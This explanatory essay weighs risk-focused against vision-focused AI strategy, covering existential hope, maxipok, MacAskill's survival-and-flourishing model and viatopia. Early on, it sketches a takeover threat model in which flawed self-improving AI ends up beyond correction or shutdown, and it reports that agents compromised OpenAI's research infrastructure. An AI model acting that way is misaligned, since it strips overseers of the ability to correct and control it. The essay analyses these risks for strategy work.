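# Combining risk identification with positive visions in AI strategy

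## What is the difference between planning against risks and planning toward a goal?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. AI governance steers these technologies through laws, treaties, company rules and public institutions. People who work on it must make choices now about systems that do not exist yet. They can ask what might go wrong and try to prevent it, or ask what outcome they want and try to bring it about.

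Planners who start from the dangers use threat models, each of which describes a bad outcome and the steps that would lead to it. Planners who start from a goal use a positive vision, which describes a future worth aiming for. That future can be an end state, a stage on the way, or a process. Norman (2026) surveyed such visions for the Effective Altruism Forum in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Norman separates visions that specify a "destination" from those that specify a "generator". A permanent settlement that divides the universe between humans and AI systems is a destination. A legal order that lets communities live by their own values, and lets people leave them, is a generator because it fixes the rules but leaves the result open.

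### One development, described twice

The automation of AI research is one example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how far this had gone at the company by September 2026. OpenAI had built what it calls a research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and over the previous six months they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Many people expect the next stage to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

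A threat model of this development might describe a company that hands more and more of its research to AI agents. Each generation of models speeds up work on the next, until capabilities grow faster than people can check them. A flaw in one model's aims goes unnoticed and carries over into the successors that model helps build. The company sees warning signs but keeps going because a rival would otherwise overtake it. In the end, nobody can correct or switch off the most capable systems.

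People inside the industry take several links in this chain seriously. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case the world needs one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun human understanding and control, and they say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. That same July, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release.

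The same development can also be treated as a goal. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), aim to build an automated researcher that remains "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". AI systems would test ideas and find mistakes, including in research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Humans would decide what is worth doing. An international organisation would help countries slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up. OpenAI also hopes for cheaper intelligence worldwide and better defences for critical infrastructure.

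The threat model shows a planner where to intervene, for instance in the checks on each new generation or in the rivalry that puts anyone who stops at a disadvantage. It does not show what the research is for, who should direct it or who should benefit. The vision answers some of those questions but is weak on where to intervene. It describes a "steerable" system, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that property in a system that improves itself.

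### Forecast, utopia, goal and plan

Debates about the future of AI often go wrong because people mistake one kind of statement for another. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which is separate from whether the outcome would be good. For example, in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, forecast a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (cited in Lermen, 2026).

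A utopia is a perfect end state. Laine and Hinder (2024) come close to describing one in *Positive visions for AI*. They imagine a world of plenty in which AI does most jobs and everyone is free for friendship, art and mastering a craft, though they expect people to still compete for status.

A goal is a condition to reach, and it can fall well short of perfection. Two examples are an automated researcher that humans can still correct and a world in which no single company controls such a system.

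The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has published both a forecast and a plan, meaning a set of steps. Its 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). In July 2026 the group followed it with *AI 2040*, first reported that month by Axios' *First look* (2026). In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

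Whether a scenario is presented as a forecast or a plan changes which objections count against it. One early reader complained that the scenario has political leaders accepting the AI safety field's worldview by 2028, which few politicians show any sign of doing. That objection would be close to decisive against a forecast, but it is weaker against a plan, because changing politicians' minds may be part of the work. Even so, a plan can't rely on steps that nobody will ever take. The group asks only that the scenario be "plausible enough to aim for".

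Forecasts and goals are also hard to separate when the forecaster can influence the outcome. Altman and Pachocki believe that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and OpenAI gives the same month as its target for an automated researcher. OpenAI is not a neutral forecaster because it is working to make its own prediction come true, and Lermen advises readers to keep the commercial context of such statements in mind.

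A plan also differs from a utopia in that it describes how to reach the goal. The person who opened the forum thread *Are there any semi-detailed future scenarios where we win* compared the situation to a voyage across an unknown sea, where a crew that avoids every reef may still be heading in the wrong direction. That person wanted to know "how did we actually get there?" rather than to read more utopias. Norman found that most published visions don't answer this question. They describe a stable world after the transition and skip the period when AI is advancing fast, institutions are unready and who will hold power is undecided.

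### Existential catastrophe and existential hope

The vocabulary of risk is more developed than the vocabulary of hope, and in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tried to put both on one scale. They began with a problem in the standard definition of existential risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept, applied it to threats of early extinction or of "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the definition excludes exactly the sort of event that people want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent and so did not meet the definition.

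Their solution uses expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. "Value" here means whatever people care about. They define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 units, any other future is worth nothing, and humanity has an 80 percent chance of flourishing. The expected value is then 80. After the regime takes power, there is only a 5 percent chance that people will overthrow it and recover their old prospects, so the expected value drops to 0.05 × 80 = 4. Because the takeover destroys 95 percent of the expected value, it is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, whatever happens later. If the regime then closes off the last means of escape, the expected value falls from 4 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe.

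If the uprising succeeds instead, expected value rises from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, an event that "causes there to be much more expected value after the event than before". (Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in fairy tales.) Existential hope is the chance of such an event, which in this example is the 5 percent chance of escape that remains under the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life on Earth was probably a real existential eucatastrophe.

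In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) thinks that a definition of catastrophe very close to this one may be the best available. Greaves measures the loss against the expected value of humanity's future, which is what would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct immediately. Greaves suggests 90 percent as a "large fraction" but considers 50 percent reasonable too.

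Greaves is more doubtful about how much the notion of existential hope adds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that averting specific threats reduces existential risk, while preparing the world for whatever may come increases existential hope. Greaves finds the link between preparation and hope unclear. If what comes is more danger, preparing for it is just an indirect way to reduce risk.

A small model in the paper makes the overlap clearer. Let S be some very good development, such as humans keeping control of AI that does AI research. Using invented numbers again, the future is worth 100 units if S happens, 10 if it does not, and 0 if humanity dies out immediately.

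| Chance of S today | Expected value today | Change if S becomes certain | Change if S becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | +45 (82%) | −45 (82%) |
| 98% | 98.2 | +1.8 (2%) | −88.2 (90%) |
| 2% | 11.8 | +88.2 (747%) | −1.8 (15%) |

With the threshold at 50 percent, if S has an even chance of happening, its success would be a eucatastrophe and its failure a catastrophe. Making S more likely then both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope. If S is already almost certain, say 98 percent likely, there is little left to gain, so the task is mainly to avert a catastrophe. If S is only 2 percent likely, there is little left to lose, and the task is mainly to achieve something good. Some of the disagreement over whether to talk about AI in terms of risk or hope may therefore come from different estimates of how things will go by default.

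Greaves allows one more exception, which depends on what people naturally call an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not, so a person could regard the settlement as a eucatastrophe without regarding its absence as a catastrophe.

According to Greaves, the concept's practical usefulness depends on whether any eucatastrophes are plausible and how much people can do, at what cost, to make them more likely. Greaves names "friendly" advanced AI as one candidate and leaves the wider question open. Anyone who proposes a positive vision therefore needs to show that it leads to recommendations that a good list of threats would not have produced anyway.

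### Why dangers have received more attention

Norman attributes the imbalance to people agreeing more easily on which futures are bad than on which are good. Mass suffering, extinction and permanent human disempowerment look bad under nearly every value system. Describing a good future requires choices that people deeply disagree about, such as how to weigh freedom against well-being, or whether digital minds matter morally.

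Not everyone agrees on which outcomes would be disasters, though. As Greaves points out, some theories of population ethics do not clearly make early extinction an enormous loss, and a few writers would welcome it for the sake of other species. Others would be glad to see AI succeed humanity. And once a list of catastrophes extends beyond extinction, its author needs some view of what is valuable to decide what belongs on it. Planning against risks therefore already relies on a minimal idea of what is good, but it has the advantage that people who share little else can accept it.

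Laine and Hinder complained in July 2024 that visions of AI's benefits "have paradoxically shrunk" as the technology came closer. Early AI safety discussions had been about colonising the universe. By 2024, in their account, people who feared imminent extinction thought about little except avoiding it, people in policy kept quiet about grand futures so as not to look strange, and progress in machine learning had led researchers to focus on concrete technical problems. *Envisioning positive futures with technology* describes one exception, a 2022 worldbuilding contest that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies, ran because it found media depictions of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian". But an organiser of a workshop on life after AGI wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that there is "still basically no plan or positive vision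 out there".

By June 2026 that assessment was too bleak, because Norman could sort the existing proposals into five broad clusters. One includes viatopia, the philosopher William MacAskill's word for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. Norman still thought the question of what to aim for was comparatively neglected, and observed that the leaders of AI companies mostly describe cured diseases, cheap energy and general prosperity without saying who will hold power afterwards.

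Advocates of more work on goals usually give three reasons. First, a vision lets planners reason back from the outcome they want to the decisions and institutions it requires, whereas "not catastrophe" covers too many futures to guide them. Second, a vision directs attention to value beyond survival, since humanity could escape every disaster and still end up with much less than it might have had. *Better Futures*, from the research group Forethought, develops this concern through a model of survival and flourishing. Third, a vision may motivate people whom constant talk of catastrophe would paralyse, though this is a claim about human behaviour that argument alone cannot settle.

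## Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

The best-known argument for putting catastrophe prevention first starts from how many people could live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support about 10²³ people, even if all of them were biological humans. On that estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling its stars.

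Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this may seem like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. Actions today might bring their settlement forward by years or decades, while an existential catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of that time. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is one percent of a billion years. Bostrom wrote that for utilitarians who want as much total well-being as possible, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

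Bostrom later condensed this into a rule, maxipok. Anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

The argument is weaker for people who care only about those who are alive now or will live anyway. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by perhaps 40 years each for the roughly six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. Bostrom considered that loss to be in the same range as poverty and disease, assuming none of those people could live to see space settled. If some of them could, speed matters too, because faster progress might keep them alive to enjoy the results.

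Even for someone who accepts all its premises, Bostrom's argument covers only safety versus speed, not safety versus other ways of making a long future better. Beckstead (2013) pointed out this gap in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. Some events permanently change the world's course without being catastrophes. For example, the small group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and Americans now find it hard to change. If choices like that also shape the far future, improving them might do as much good as preventing a disaster. Beckstead argued only that the size of the future does not settle whether it would.

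Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk already covers many of these shifts, since getting stuck forever in a "radically suboptimal state" counts as an existential catastrophe. He added that the concept is most useful when likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. They might divide this way if any decent civilisation tends to drift toward the best one over time. If futures vary by degrees, planners need "a more complicated calculation".

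### Survival times flourishing

Forethought's *Better Futures* essays give a simple version of that calculation. William MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) separates two ways to improve the future, and his *Supplement* (2026) sets out the full model. Surviving, S, is the probability that nothing this century makes the future nearly worthless. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of a "best feasible future", which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well a person thinks things could go.

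The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving times the value of the future in that case, plus the chance of not surviving times the value in that case. The second part is close to zero by definition, because MacAskill counts a future as "not surviving" only if its value lies within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. Dropping it leaves

V = S × F

In MacAskill's illustration, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so the value of the future, V, is 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise V to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Fixing everything that makes surviving futures fall short would raise V to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1.

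Other starting points give very different answers:

| S | F | Value now | Gain if S rises to 1 | Gain if F rises to 1 | Where the larger gain lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | Flourishing, 361 times |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | Flourishing, 36 times |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.325 | Flourishing, 1.9 times |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Survival, 4 times |
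| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | Survival, 2.25 times |

Perfect survival would add F − SF, and perfect flourishing would add S − SF. Both expressions subtract the same amount, so perfecting the lower factor offers the larger gain. The same holds for small steps, because one extra percentage point of F adds 0.01 × S and one extra point of S adds 0.01 × F. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, a point of flourishing adds as much as eight points of survival.

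More room for improvement doesn't always mean a higher return on effort, though. Suppose a grant could raise F by 0.1 of a percentage point or S by 0.9 of a point. With the same starting values, spending it on flourishing adds 0.0008, while spending it on survival adds 0.0009. Survival is the better use of the grant despite having far less room to improve, because the money buys more than eight times as many points there. The model doesn't estimate how many points a grant will buy.

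### Why a surviving world might still fall short

MacAskill's example depends almost entirely on F being low, and many people would not expect it to be. They might imagine what Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) calls "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people are free to live as they like, with no wars, little suffering and a restored natural world. They might think this future has most of what anyone could want.

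MacAskill and his co-author, Fin Moorhouse, answer that such a world could lose most of its potential value through one bad mistake without its inhabitants noticing. Their leading example is digital minds. If such minds can have good or bad lives and people own them like software, an otherwise good society might treat the great majority of its members badly. If digital minds get full voting rights instead, they might soon outvote humans on everything, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values are especially important. A society might also leave distant stars to whoever claims them first, or fill the universe with blissful machines that have no friendships or knowledge. Past societies made errors on this scale. Most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or something comparable, and often even the victims did not see this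 as wrong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many such factors, so that a very low score on any one of them removes most of the value. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so adding one halves the expected product. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The typical result is therefore a small fraction of what is feasible.

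The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also do better at dividing up space. If all five factors moved together perfectly, the expected product would be one sixth, more than five times the figure under independence. The real figure presumably lies in between. The model also doesn't let any factor fall below zero, so it leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

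According to the essay's more technical argument, nearly all the theories of value it considers are "fussy", meaning that few likely futures come close to the best by their standards. For example, if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies.

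Most theories that put a ceiling on value are fussy too. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is so small that the ceiling hardly affects it, and value again grows roughly in proportion to resources. If the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution, and the theory totals good and bad things separately, then even one part in 10²² of bad things spoils the result. That is about one star system's worth in a civilisation that fills every star it can reach. A theory avoids this problem if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then adding a single happy star system to a universe whose vast happiness exactly balances its vast suffering would take that universe from worthless to near-best, which is hard to believe.

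In this framework, a value of 0.1 means that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 10 percent chance of a best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Few people would trade the utopia for that gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and that it favours a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. A reader who trusts the ordinary reaction to such gambles has a reason to set F much higher. At 0.9, survival is again the larger problem, as the last row of the table shows.

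Moorhouse cautioned in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum that describing a future as only a tiny fraction as good as the best one makes it sound barren. Its joy and freedom would still be real, and it could be far better than the world today.

People who aim for a narrow target may still have a good chance of hitting it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for flight. F will be low only if future people also fail to aim well, and the series argues that they probably will fail.

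### The argument against maxipok

MacAskill and Guive Assadi took up Bostrom's condition about two categories in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They grant strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future, and reject maxipok anyway. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Maxipok sets the right priorities only if nearly all the good that people can do for the long-term future comes from making existential catastrophe less likely.
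2. That would be so if futures were either nearly worthless or extremely good, with little in between, and no action could change this. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy.
3. The arguments for Dichotomy are weak, and there are general reasons to doubt it.
4. Maxipok might also be right if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. But lock-in, the fixing of values, institutions or a distribution of power so firmly that later generations cannot change them, could make other choices permanent too.
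5. Some actions may therefore rival the best ways of reducing existential risk while doing little to reduce it.

One of their examples shows how the rule could even do harm. In it, there is a 1 percent risk that terrorists will kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also lock in some authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If an unharmed future is worth 100 units, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. Preventing extinction adds 1 unit, but making the future worse takes away 5. Someone following maxipok would count only the gain and choose the government. The example depends on its numbers, and the government would be worth having if the risk were above 5 percent.

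#### Are futures all or nothing?

Bostrom suggested that good civilisations converge on the best one. As a counterexample, MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who might learn what is morally right and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments in the first place. A better case for convergence is that once people are rich enough, another galaxy does almost nothing for their comfort, so even a weak wish to do good could lead them to spend most of their resources on it. The reply is that some selfish desires never run out, such as when many people each want to be richer than everyone else. People who do spend their galaxies on moral goals may also have the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

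Dichotomy could also hold if value has a low ceiling, which would make a good enough future easy to reach. But badness does not seem to have a matching floor, because it always seems possible to make a hellish future twice as bad by making it larger. On a theory with a low ceiling and no floor, a minuscule chance of a universe full of suffering outweighs everything good, so human extinction starts to look desirable, which is contrary to Maxipok.

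The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that the rest are almost worthless in comparison. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right, since neither finding is much evidence about minds that do not exist yet.

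Their general objections do not depend on settling these questions. Groups might divide space among themselves and use their shares very differently. The total value would then depend on how much each group holds, and could fall anywhere between worthless and near-best. This argument is strongest when there are few groups. If millions of groups each took a small share, their differences might average out, and the total could be hard for anyone to influence.

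Even someone who gives Dichotomy a 50 percent chance, and otherwise expects a smooth spread of outcomes, should put substantial probability on futures in the middle. A defender of maxipok can answer that Dichotomy should count for more because more is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point, because a more extreme theory would have higher stakes and count for even more. This appeal to uncertainty is the paper's strongest argument against making maxipok the only priority, because a defender has to be confident in Dichotomy, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence.

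#### Can anything else last?

Most political arrangements don't last, but MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could lock some in. They judge such lock-in to be at least as likely this century as extinction, and support this judgement with two mechanisms. An AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups in many places and check itself against the original, so its goals need not drift the way human institutions' goals do. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first division of space could last indefinitely. Temporary advantages might then become permanent. For example, a dictator who holds power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and could have AGI before those 20 years end.

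If none of this is right and only extinction has lasting effects, the rule that follows is to preserve civilisation of any kind, rather than maxipok. That rule would give no reason to prevent AI systems from replacing humanity, since they would carry on a civilisation with human origins.

The weak point is prediction, because an effect has to be permanent and people also have to know which changes to pursue. Beckstead noted that even when a decision obviously matters, as with the framing of the US Constitution, it is hard to say in advance what to do. This is a more serious problem for improving institutions than for preventing extinction, where everyone at least knows which outcome to avoid.

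### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom called maxipok a "rule of thumb", so one awkward case does not refute it. It should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than they would with another rule they might realistically adopt. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stricter version of maxipok, which says that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. A single good counterexample refutes that version, but Bostrom may never have held it.

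Maxipok is also easy to agree on, an advantage the paper does not address. The United States, China and Russia could all promise not to end the world without settling whose values should shape it. They would find it much harder to agree on which institutions to make permanent.

The proposed replacement is to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". Bostrom warned Beckstead about this sort of move in 2013, because a principle that is weakened enough turns into "do what is best", which is correct but useless. MacAskill and Assadi do have some concrete suggestions. Governments could write expiry dates into treaties on space and digital rights, ban claims on other star systems for now, or keep any one country or company from controlling AGI. But nobody has shown that pursuing these proposals would do more good than following maxipok.

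Part of the dispute is about how to classify losses. In MacAskill's example, a world has an expected value of 8 units out of 100. If it gets stuck at 2, it loses three quarters of its expected value. By the 50 percent threshold that Greaves considers reasonable, that is an existential catastrophe, so under maxipok, planners should prevent it. In MacAskill's model, the same event counts as a loss of flourishing, because 2 percent is not close enough to zero for the world to count as not having survived. The more losses count as existential, the less the two sides disagree about what to do. They still disagree about smaller permanent losses, such as the 5 percent in the world government example.

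### If AI takeover is likely

Many people who work on AI risk would consider S = 0.8 too high. If the chance of AI takeover is much higher than 20%, there is far more room to improve the odds of survival than MacAskill's example allows.

This objection is correct, but it holds only under more pessimistic assumptions than its supporters may realise. With an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and F still at 0.1, perfect survival would add 0.08 and perfect flourishing 0.18, so flourishing is still the larger problem. The order reverses only when S drops below F, which here means a chance of catastrophe above 90 percent. A pessimist who puts survival first on grounds of scale must therefore either be nearly certain of catastrophe or believe that a surviving world would do fairly well.

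The pessimist has a better argument about timing. Takeover could come soon, while the division of distant galaxies can wait for wiser people with better AI advisers. MacAskill accepts that some flourishing problems come later than takeover, that AI will do more of the work on them, and that early efforts may prove irrelevant. But he thinks some of this work could still be very valuable even after a 90 percent discount, because some opportunities to act will end early. In a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, he called the argument for leaving the matter until later "generally overstated". That reply is fair for decisions that AI itself may lock in, such as what values to give the most capable systems, but it is less convincing for dividing up distant galaxies.

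MacAskill also argues that human extinction would be a smaller loss than people assume. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle the space that humans would have used. This makes preventing a deadly pandemic look somewhat less valuable, but it barely weakens the case for preventing AI takeover, because an AI system that spread through the galaxy could displace those successors too.

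### How much can anyone do?

MacAskill writes about tractability, or how much progress extra effort produces, "If the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails here." One person or company can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rights for digital minds and rules for space need laws, often international ones. Some people will have selfish reasons to oppose these laws. For example, owners of AI systems may not want those systems to have rights.

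MacAskill nevertheless roughly estimates that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than that of survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. MacAskill treats neglect and tractability as roughly cancelling out. Taken literally, this would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival, or anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times if the two ranges vary independently. MacAskill concludes only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark". This caution is wise, because the tractability figure is a guess and is linked to the neglect figure. Few people care about the distant future of the galaxy, so few work on it and it is hard to recruit more. There is also large hidden demand for survival. At the US government's usual value for a statistical life, about $10 million, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point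 cut in the risk that they are all killed.

Supporters sometimes leave out the caveats. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* says that *Better Futures* shows improving good futures is a better use of extra effort than reducing existential risk. The figures don't support a claim that strong.

The best evidence for optimism is the history of AI safety. A decade ago it seemed a hopeless field with almost nowhere to work or donate, and MacAskill was among the sceptics. Then researchers found small versions of the problem that they could study in existing systems, and the field grew. Work on flourishing might follow the same path by starting with the values of today's AI models or the law of asteroid mining. But AI safety is only one success, and speculative fields that went nowhere are easier to forget. Its growth also took many years. MacAskill thinks the neglected areas look better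 if AGI is at least three years away, and OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher sooner than that.

A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objected that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk either. Slowing AI development might lower the risk, or it might let a more careless developer build advanced AI first. If the objection is right, survival work and work on improving the future both have uncertain returns, and the advantage of survival work is smaller than it looks.

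Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to a small island, and on their own account a ship that sails for it will probably miss. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why we shouldn't improve the ship instead and settle for much better waters than these. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill answers that nobody should commit to a particular ideal today, and that the aim should be viatopia, a state from which society can find its own way. This brings the two positions close together. It also means that the value of reaching the island is a poor guide to how much good the next few improvements to the ship would do.

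### Futures worse than extinction

The model assumes that F is positive. If surviving futures are bad on average, raising S makes things worse.

Suppose a surviving world has a 90 percent chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 10 percent chance of one filled with suffering, worth −1. Then F is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08. Replacing the terrible futures with empty ones, worth 0, would more than double F to 0.18. If the terrible futures were worth −2 instead, F would be −0.02, and preventing extinction would do harm on average until those futures became less likely or less bad.

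Maxipok handles this poorly because it depends only on the probability of an acceptable outcome and ignores how bad the others are. Bostrom saw the difficulty and told Beckstead that lowering the probability of negative-value outcomes was "obviously important". But the example also counts against the emphasis of *Better Futures*, because the easiest way to raise F might be to prevent the worst futures rather than perfect the good ones. Moorhouse said in the thread that the series left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill likewise accepts that preventing them may be the top priority for people with some values.

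### Actions that change both factors

Few policies affect only one factor. Suppose a treaty on AI raises S from 0.80 to 0.82 and F from 0.10 to 0.11. The value of the future then rises from 0.08 to 0.0902. The change in survival alone accounts for 0.002 of that gain, the change in flourishing alone for 0.008, and the two together for the remaining 0.0002. An analyst who judged the treaty only by the catastrophes it prevented would miss about four fifths of its benefit. In the world government example, the same analyst would count the benefit to survival but miss a larger loss in flourishing.

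The factors may also be linked before anyone acts. If the worlds that need saving are mostly badly run, preventing a catastrophe is worth less. MacAskill imagines two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and flourishing of 0.19, while the badly run one has a 38 percent risk and flourishing of 0.01. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance (38/40) that they saved the badly run world. The expected flourishing of the saved world is therefore 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019, about a fifth of the 0.10 average across both worlds.

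The link could also run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can produce far more intelligence than people now think, AI takeover is more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also achieve more. MacAskill thinks this effect is weaker, but admits that this is debatable. The example of the badly run world also suggests an obvious strategy, since running that world better would both lower the risk and increase flourishing.

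A pause in AI development is the most discussed policy of this kind. One participant in the thread argued for pausing as soon as possible, to allow more safety work and give people time to study how AI systems should reason about ethics. Another replied that a pause might be ten times more useful in two years, when AI could help with those questions, but still supported efforts to make an international pause possible. Both wanted the extra time to improve the chances of both survival and flourishing.

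## Does a strategy need a picture of the ideal society, or only of a good next stage?

A pause in AI development would give people more time, but they would still have to decide what to do with it. Some philosophers would first define an ideal society and then work toward it. Others would fix the worst problems one at a time without defining an ideal. Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose aiming for a good next stage, from which later generations could choose better than anyone can today. The dispute is older than AI, and many of the best arguments come from political philosophy and economics.

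### Aiming at an ideal

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave the best-known modern defence of starting with an ideal. He first asked what a just society would look like if everyone followed its rules and conditions were favourable, and only then turned to injustice and disobedience. He thought that understanding the ideal was the only basis for dealing with those problems systematically. Reformers can also use an ideal to decide which compromises should be temporary. For example, a country that gives its government emergency powers in wartime needs some idea of normal political life to know what to restore afterwards.

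The usual objection to picturing an ideal society is that later generations come to reject the ideal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill notes that many supposed utopias since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian now. Each generation was confident that it understood the perfect society, and its descendants found its mistakes obvious. MacAskill expects that any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to wiser successors.

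This record is the strongest evidence against trying to build an ideal society completely and permanently. A planner can instead treat an ideal as a working guess and revise it along the way, but revision becomes harder as people gain the power to make arrangements permanent. Plato's readers could ignore the *Republic*, but a government that used advanced AI to enforce its ideal might leave later generations no way to correct it.

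### Fixing the worst problems first

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that reformers should look for and fight the most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good, an approach he called piecemeal engineering. People who disagree about the perfect society can still agree that a famine is bad. Small reforms also let people learn. If a new health insurance scheme works badly, the government can see what went wrong and repair it, but if it remakes all of society at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. A blueprint for a whole society also needs a strong central government to carry it out over decades, and such a government tends to silence the complaints that would reveal its errors.

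Popper thought reformers could hope for an ideal state but should not use it to choose their next step. The weakness of this method is that it relies on people surviving their mistakes, so it works for something a government can repair, such as an insurance scheme, but not for an AI takeover.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a more optimistic version called "protopia", a state slightly better than yesterday's and a process with no destination. In *The Inevitable* (2016), Kelly accepts that new technologies create almost as many problems as they solve, but thinks the small net benefit adds up. If life improved by 1 percent a year, it would be about twice as good after 70 years. This calculation, too, assumes that no disaster wipes out the gains.

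MacAskill likes much about this approach but considers it insufficient for the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together and people will have to rank them. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in security and wisdom. A rule of fixing urgent problems doesn't settle this, and it may tempt people to sacrifice the long term for quick gains.

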